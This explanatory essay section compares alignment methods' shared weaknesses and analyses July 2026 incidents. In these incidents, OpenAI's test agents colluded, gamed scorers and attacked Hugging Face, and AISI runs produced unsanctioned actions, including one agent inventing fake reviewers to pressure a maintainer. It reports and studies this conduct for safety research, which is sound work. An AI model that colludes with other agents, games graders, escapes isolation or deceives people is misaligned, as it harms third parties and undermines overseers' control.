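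In Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, Chierici, Reid and O'Callaghan recommend treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign. Owners would have to apply this advice selectively, because unanimous answers are usually right on some tasks, such as the competition mathematics problems. It would make sense for a person to check a sample of the unanimous decisions in unfamiliar cases.

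### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

AI companies also combine several methods of training a model to behave as intended, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven such methods share the same weaknesses.

Three of the seven methods fit easily into current training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI's judgements instead. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The other four are less established:

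- Debate has two AIs argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering changes patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains stronger AIs on the results.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai listed seven conditions that could cause problems and used published research and their own reasoning to judge which methods might fail under each. The table shows their judgments, except for three combinations of method and condition that they marked as unclear.

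| Condition | Methods that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of the method | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
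| Training on one narrow bad habit causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three methods that fit current training share the most weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and RLHF has five of them, so a developer who used all three methods would still face five conditions under which all three might fail. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

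These verdicts are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. Some verdicts are also inconsistent within the paper. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as having no problem with faked good behaviour or collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both.

A yes-or-no verdict also cannot show how often methods fail together, because methods that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. The table can help identify where to look for common causes, but it cannot be used to estimate β, the share of failures that affect every layer at once.

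Dung and Mai left monitoring and other outside controls out of their comparison, but consider them promising additions because these controls work so differently from training methods. Evidence about how such controls fail comes mainly from incidents.

### Agents that should have worked alone

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The company intended each agent to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

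Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that found the message board joined the attack. This 58 per cent rate can't be generalised to all such agents, because Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched. The count also doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another, since about 700 out of 1,200 would join if each decided separately with a 58 per cent chance.

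The messages and the agents' written reasoning are much better evidence of influence. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Anderson quotes an agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue the attack.

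Communication also lets one agent's rare discovery spread to all the others. If each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will find it. On average, only about one agent can use the weakness if they are isolated, but all 1,200 can if they communicate and any one of them finds it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes in a summary of the full report how one agent devised a way to extract data from Hugging Face and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

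A design that relies on independent copies therefore also relies on whatever keeps them apart. Even perfect isolation would not have made these agents fully independent, because a single internal research model produced most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent. The incident also strengthens the objection that the agents in Drexler's scheme could collude, since Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. However, these agents lacked the different training and opposed goals that Drexler recommends.

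The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. They had more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

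### Runs that behaved differently

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

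| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Mythos 5 took no recorded unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. Voting relies on this kind of variation between runs. If three independent runs each have a 21 per cent chance of taking an unsanctioned action, the chance that at least one does so is 51 per cent, but the chance that two or more do is only 11 per cent. Voting on each action would probably reduce the risk further, because a harmful action would pass only if at least two runs proposed it at the same point.

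The calculation is optimistic, however, because AISI's runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and agents in later runs found and used them. Some of the variation may also have come from the tasks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although AISI saw the same behaviour in runs that had the necessary instructions.

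The difference between the models supports O'Keefe's view that safety depends partly on the model. If the runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance about one time in 50. The runs were linked, so that figure is less certain, but the two models did behave differently under broadly similar outside conditions.

In the most serious attempt, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented reviewers to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The invented reviewers were worthless as a second opinion, so stopping the attempt depended on the maintainer's own judgement. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it considers the margin of safety narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant.

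Monitoring also helped, though late. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice unusual data leaving its systems until 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour. The monitoring system covered AISI's general security, and no system monitored the test itself as it ran.

### Safeguards with a common cause

OpenAI's safeguards in July depended heavily on one shared service, which supplied software packages to its agents. Flaws in that service compromised the barriers isolating the agents from each other and from the internet. Like the safety mechanisms in the bomb at Goldsboro, these two barriers gave less protection than the same number of independent ones would have.

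OpenAI's August 2026 technical report shows that the service had caused trouble before. Agents were already exchanging messages through it in May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the service, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy agent activity made the service unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were communicating through the service again the next day.

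Repairing known flaws thus did not remove the common cause, and agents kept searching for a way to finish their tasks, much as an attacker looks for new inputs that fool every member of an ensemble. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

Separate organisations can also remove the same protections for the same reason. Both OpenAI and AISI had turned off filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. AISI had also allowed internet access, and it describes these choices as common practice in tests of leading models. According to Anderson, OpenAI had also disabled monitoring systems during its tests.

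*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI described other incidents, involving AISI and the testing company Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Separate incidents can still share a cause, such as a widespread testing practice. If several AI developers use the same contractor, one mistake in its test set-up could affect all of them, even if their own safeguards have nothing in common.

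AISI now plans tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and checks that agents can solve their tasks by permitted means. The checks reduce the pressure to break the rules, and the other two measures limit what an agent can do if it breaks them anyway. OpenAI's plans cover both its security and the training of its models. The news site CyberScoop reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is how well a model's aims match what its developers intended.

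### The missing comparison

The best way to measure the value of outside safeguards would be to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them. Neither OpenAI nor AISI appears to have published such a comparison for the models involved in these incidents. OpenAI states that its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. That may well be true, but detecting one known attack is different from preventing others. With the guardrails active, agents might also have behaved differently or searched for ways around them. The outside investigators could not settle the matter because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

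AISI's results can be used to estimate how large a comparison would have to be. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of its runs. If safeguards halved that rate, a tester would need about 530 runs with them and 530 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Complete prevention would be much easier to detect. If 122 runs with safeguards had produced no unsanctioned actions, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 600. In either case, the tester would have to make sure that agents in one run could not leave anything behind for agents in another.

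The July incidents had no comparison group, so they cannot show how many of the 700 agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had never exchanged messages. They also cannot show whether one agent would have been safer than many for the same amount of work, or how often such actions would occur in ordinary use with the usual protections.

Incident reports also give a distorted picture of how well safeguards work. A harmful command that a permission check blocks may never be reported, and a harmful action that every safeguard misses may go unnoticed. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones. To calculate rates, researchers would also need the number of runs that passed without trouble, which AISI's report includes.

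However, a single incident can disprove a claim that something will not happen. The attack on Hugging Face shows that launching agents separately is not enough to keep them independent. To measure how much a safeguard helps, the owner of the database job could test it on a copy of the data with no connection to the real database or the internet. The owner could plant hidden instructions in some of the addresses, run the agent several hundred times with a filter and several hundred times without it, and restore the copy after every run.
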